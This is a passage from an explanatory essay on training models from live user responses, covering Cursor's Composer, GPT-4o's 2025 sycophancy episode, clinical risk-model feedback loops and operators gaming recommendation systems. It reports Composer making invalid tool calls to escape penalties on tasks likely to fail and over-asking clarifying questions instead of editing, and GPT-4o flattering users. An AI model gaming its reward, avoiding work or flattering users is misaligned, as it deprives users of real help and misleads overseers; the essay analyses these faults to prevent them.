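With their default values ($\alpha \approx 0.077$ and $\beta \approx 0.115$), a ten-character suggestion is worth showing at an acceptance probability of only 9%. In a test with nine people, reading took even less time, at 10 milliseconds for a correct suggestion and 50 for a wrong one, whatever the length. If only typing speed mattered, almost every suggestion would therefore be worth showing, which would greatly annoy many people. Chitnis and colleagues suggest that satisfaction and convenience matter too, and cite earlier work in which people preferred having suggestions even when these slowed them down. People's willingness to accept suggestions is therefore weak evidence that they work faster with them.

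### Training a coding agent on live responses

In March 2026 Cursor described a similar loop for Composer, its coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, explain that the company collects users' responses to the current version, converts them into rewards, updates the model and runs a set of tests to check that it hasn't become worse. It can release a new version about every five hours. In a randomised comparison, the company reports these changes:

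| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Response delay | −10.3% |

Edits that stay in the code are better evidence than clicks on "accept", but the gains are small, and the post gives no sample sizes or margins of error.

Cursor's training of Composer went wrong in its handling of invalid *tool calls*, the fixed-format requests Composer uses to read files and run commands. At first, Cursor discarded any example that contained an invalid call. Suppose a task has a 20% chance of success, and the reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure. Attempting the task then has an expected reward of −0.6, but making an invalid call avoids any penalty because the example is discarded. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those calls as failures.

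The second fault was harder to see because the behaviour was sometimes right. Part of the reward depended on Composer's edits, and Composer received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Questions are useful when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in this reward discouraged Composer from asking too many, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward.

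In both cases, the model could avoid a bad score by not attempting the task. A reward of zero for making no suggestion makes sense for Tab, because the programmer can go on typing, but an agent asked to fix a bug has failed if it does nothing. The invoice firm would face the same problem if rejected holds counted against the model and "no recommendation" carried no penalty, since training would then push the model to abstain on the hardest invoices. The firm should therefore track how often the system abstains, as well as the override rate.

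### Recommendations that nobody sees any more

Operators can't override a recommendation that the system has stopped making. If dropping it was a mistake, the log will never contain the responses that could reveal this. Singh and colleagues call this the no-self-correction problem and illustrate it with an imagined healthcare organisation that has trained its clinicians to refer too few patients to cardiologists:

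1. The system recommends referrals, and clinicians override them.
2. The model learns to give referrals a lower value, so the system recommends them less often.
3. A small group of patients who need a cardiologist no longer get flagged.
4. Some of them become seriously ill, but their records show only a general decline, with no link to the missing referral.

Meanwhile, all the usual indicators look good: the override rate is low, the model's values are consistent with clinicians' choices, and the estimates of clinicians' skill have stabilized.

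Singh and colleagues propose occasionally showing low-ranked recommendations and checking them against cases kept out of training. They also suggest comparing the system with medical guidelines and keeping a list of recommendations it has stopped making. The independent check is essential because clinicians who overrode the referrals before would probably do so again, and those overrides would reinforce the model's low ranking of them.

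Showing low-ranked recommendations also takes up reading time and adds to fatigue, and automation bias means that some patients would get a referral they didn't need. If one in 50 of the dropped referrals was needed, the organisation would have to show about 150 to have a 95% chance of including even one that was needed, and about 147 of them would be unnecessary. The organisation can show fewer by choosing patients for whom guidelines recommend a referral. If one in five of those patients needs it, 14 are enough, but this search will miss needed referrals that the guidelines don't recommend either.

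A cheaper option for the invoice firm is to keep running the old version without showing its recommendations, and to audit a random sample of the invoices it would have held. In the opening example, a sample of 40 dropped customs holds would contain 26 faulty invoices on average, more than enough to show that dropping the holds was a mistake.

### User ratings and GPT-4o's flattery

Ratings of a chatbot's answers resemble acceptances, because they record what a user thought at that moment. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes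 that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' response and released the update. The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because it relied on users' approval, which flattery tends to increase.

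The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in a forum post titled *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It has since said it will block a release over behavioural problems even when the trial results look good.

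This explanation doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI called it an early assessment, and several changes that had each looked beneficial may have contributed. OpenAI also says the ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considers it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

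*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) supports a position between these two. It describes a model that predicts how often users will give an answer a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the real rate. But the paper warns that training on this signal alone would overweight a positive tone, and it recommends separate checks for accuracy, helpfulness and safety. Predicting approval more accurately wouldn't fix this, because approval itself is a poor measure of whether an answer is good.

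The invoice system could develop a similar fault without flattery. Paying an invoice is less work for the clerks than holding it, so a system trained on acceptance would tend to recommend payment.

### Outcomes that the recommendation has changed

Training on outcomes avoids much of this, but operators' decisions can change the outcomes. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, discuss a model that predicts whether a patient will be readmitted to hospital unexpectedly within 30 days. If the predicted risk is high, the clinician may book a follow-up appointment for five days after discharge. If the appointment prevents the readmission, the prediction looks like a false alarm in the data.

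Suppose 100 patients have a score of 0.6, which is correct for patients who get no follow-up, and a follow-up halves the risk. Clinicians book one for 80 of the patients. The number who return to hospital is

$$20 \times 0.6 + 80 \times 0.3 = 36.$$

A developer who recalibrates the model on these outcomes will lower the score to 0.36. With a cut-off of 0.5, the system will then stop recommending follow-ups for these patients. If clinicians stop booking the follow-ups, 60 of the next 100 patients will return, and the next recalibration will raise the score again.

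Predictions can also influence the outcomes they predict. Feng and colleagues mention that a hospital may be more likely to readmit emergency patients whom the model had marked as high-risk. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates this feedback. Each positive decision made a positive outcome 20% more likely, and each negative decision made it 20% less likely. A model retrained on the results drifted away from the underlying probabilities, and its predictions ended up about 0.2 too high for one group and 0.2 too low for another.

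#### Learning from patients who got no treatment

One remedy is to check the model only on patients who received no extra treatment, because their outcomes are unaltered. In the example, 12 of the 20 patients without a follow-up return to hospital, which matches the predicted 60%. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows when this works. The hospital has to compare patients with the same score, since untreated patients as a group are mostly low-risk. Among patients with the same score, the choice of treatment must also be unrelated to their risk, after allowing for anything else on record. If clinicians book follow-ups for those who look frail, the other 20 will be healthier than average and the score will seem too high. The hospital can still detect a change in risk over time if the size of this distortion stays constant.

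The remedy also works less well the more clinicians trust the model. In one simulation, clinicians who trusted the model treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50%, so hardly any high-risk patients went untreated. When the true risk changed mainly among high-risk patients, the monitoring program took much longer to detect the change than it did when clinicians ignored the model. Trust made little difference when the risk changed equally at both ends of the scale.

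A hospital could instead let chance decide some treatments. If high-risk patients have a one-in-ten chance of getting no follow-up, the outcome of each patient who gets none counts ten times, to represent similar patients who got one. In the 2023 simulations, randomisation sped up detection when the risk changed for patients with a follow-up, but slowed it when the risk changed for patients without one, because it left fewer patients in that group. Denying follow-up to high-risk patients at random is also hard to justify. For this example, Feng and colleagues conclude that a hospital could reasonably use ordinary data and test for overconfident predictions in particular groups of patients.

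### Operators who know that their overrides count

If clerks know that the firm trains its model on their overrides, they may override recommendations to influence future ones. A clerk who is tired of customs holds could reject every recommended hold, including those she thinks are right, until the system stops recommending them. If her manager judges her by her override rate, she may instead accept recommendations she doubts.

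The evidence that people behave this way comes from consumer services. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), a large study of observed behaviour, found that people change what they watch or listen to, and which items they mark as liked or disliked, to shape later recommendations. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) describes a hypothetical user who enjoys an occasional comedy video but doesn't click on it because she doesn't want the system to fill her page with comedy. A developer would be wrong to interpret the missing click as dislike.

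*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), by contrast, expects such behaviour to be limited because people rarely think through how a complicated system will respond and have little reason to try. That seems plausible for a service with millions of users, but less so for a team of five clerks, each of whom supplies about a fifth of the training data and sees the same kinds of invoice every day. None of these works studied people who use a recommendation system in their job, so it is unclear how often this happens at work.

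Giving skilled operators more weight could make the problem worse. Singh and colleagues rate predictable operators as more skilled, so an operator could raise her rating by making predictable choices in routine cases, and then override the recommendations she wants to get rid of.

The invoice firm can reduce the temptation by giving clerks a separate way to ask for changes to the system. One button would settle the invoice, and another would ask a person to review whether the system should treat such invoices differently. The firm should also keep override rates out of performance appraisals. Hiding the training from clerks would be a poor solution, because they would probably notice that the recommendations respond to their decisions and would then have reason to distrust the firm.

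### The case for frequent updates

Learning from live responses also has advantages. Jackson and colleagues point out that developers can simulate a programmer's computer much more easily than they can simulate the programmer. A model trained only in simulation may therefore do badly with real people, a problem that live data avoids. Frequent updates also keep the data matched to the current version of the model, which reduces the risk of reinforcing a behaviour past the point where it helps.

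They further argue that live use exposes faults. In a simulation, a model that games its reward just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object. Each attempt at gaming then "essentially becomes a bug report". This argument depends on the reward reflecting what users need, but GPT-4o's early users liked the faulty version. Cursor noticed Composer's needless questions because it was also monitoring how often the model made edits. A company that updates every five hours can correct a fault the same day, but only if it tracks a measure other than the reward. In the meantime, each update can send a new fault to every user.

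Frequent retraining can also keep a model calibrated as conditions change. In 2022 simulations by Feng and colleagues, a small shift in patients' risk set off an alarm in fewer than half of the runs with a retrained model, often because retraining had already corrected the probabilities. After a large shift, retraining did not fix the problem in time and delayed the typical alarm by 80 patients. In their test of a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery, a fixed version set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version adapted and stayed well calibrated. These models learned from patients' outcomes. Feng and colleagues recommend keeping the data for monitoring separate from the data for retraining.

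How often a system should retrain therefore depends on how quickly reliable outcomes arrive. Composer usually gets a response within an hour of suggesting an edit, but the invoice firm may not discover a faulty invoice until the year-end audit. If it retrained every five hours, it would have almost nothing new to learn from except its clerks' clicks. It could still correct price lists and broken rules on the day somebody reports them, and recalibrate the model whenever a new batch of audited invoices is ready.
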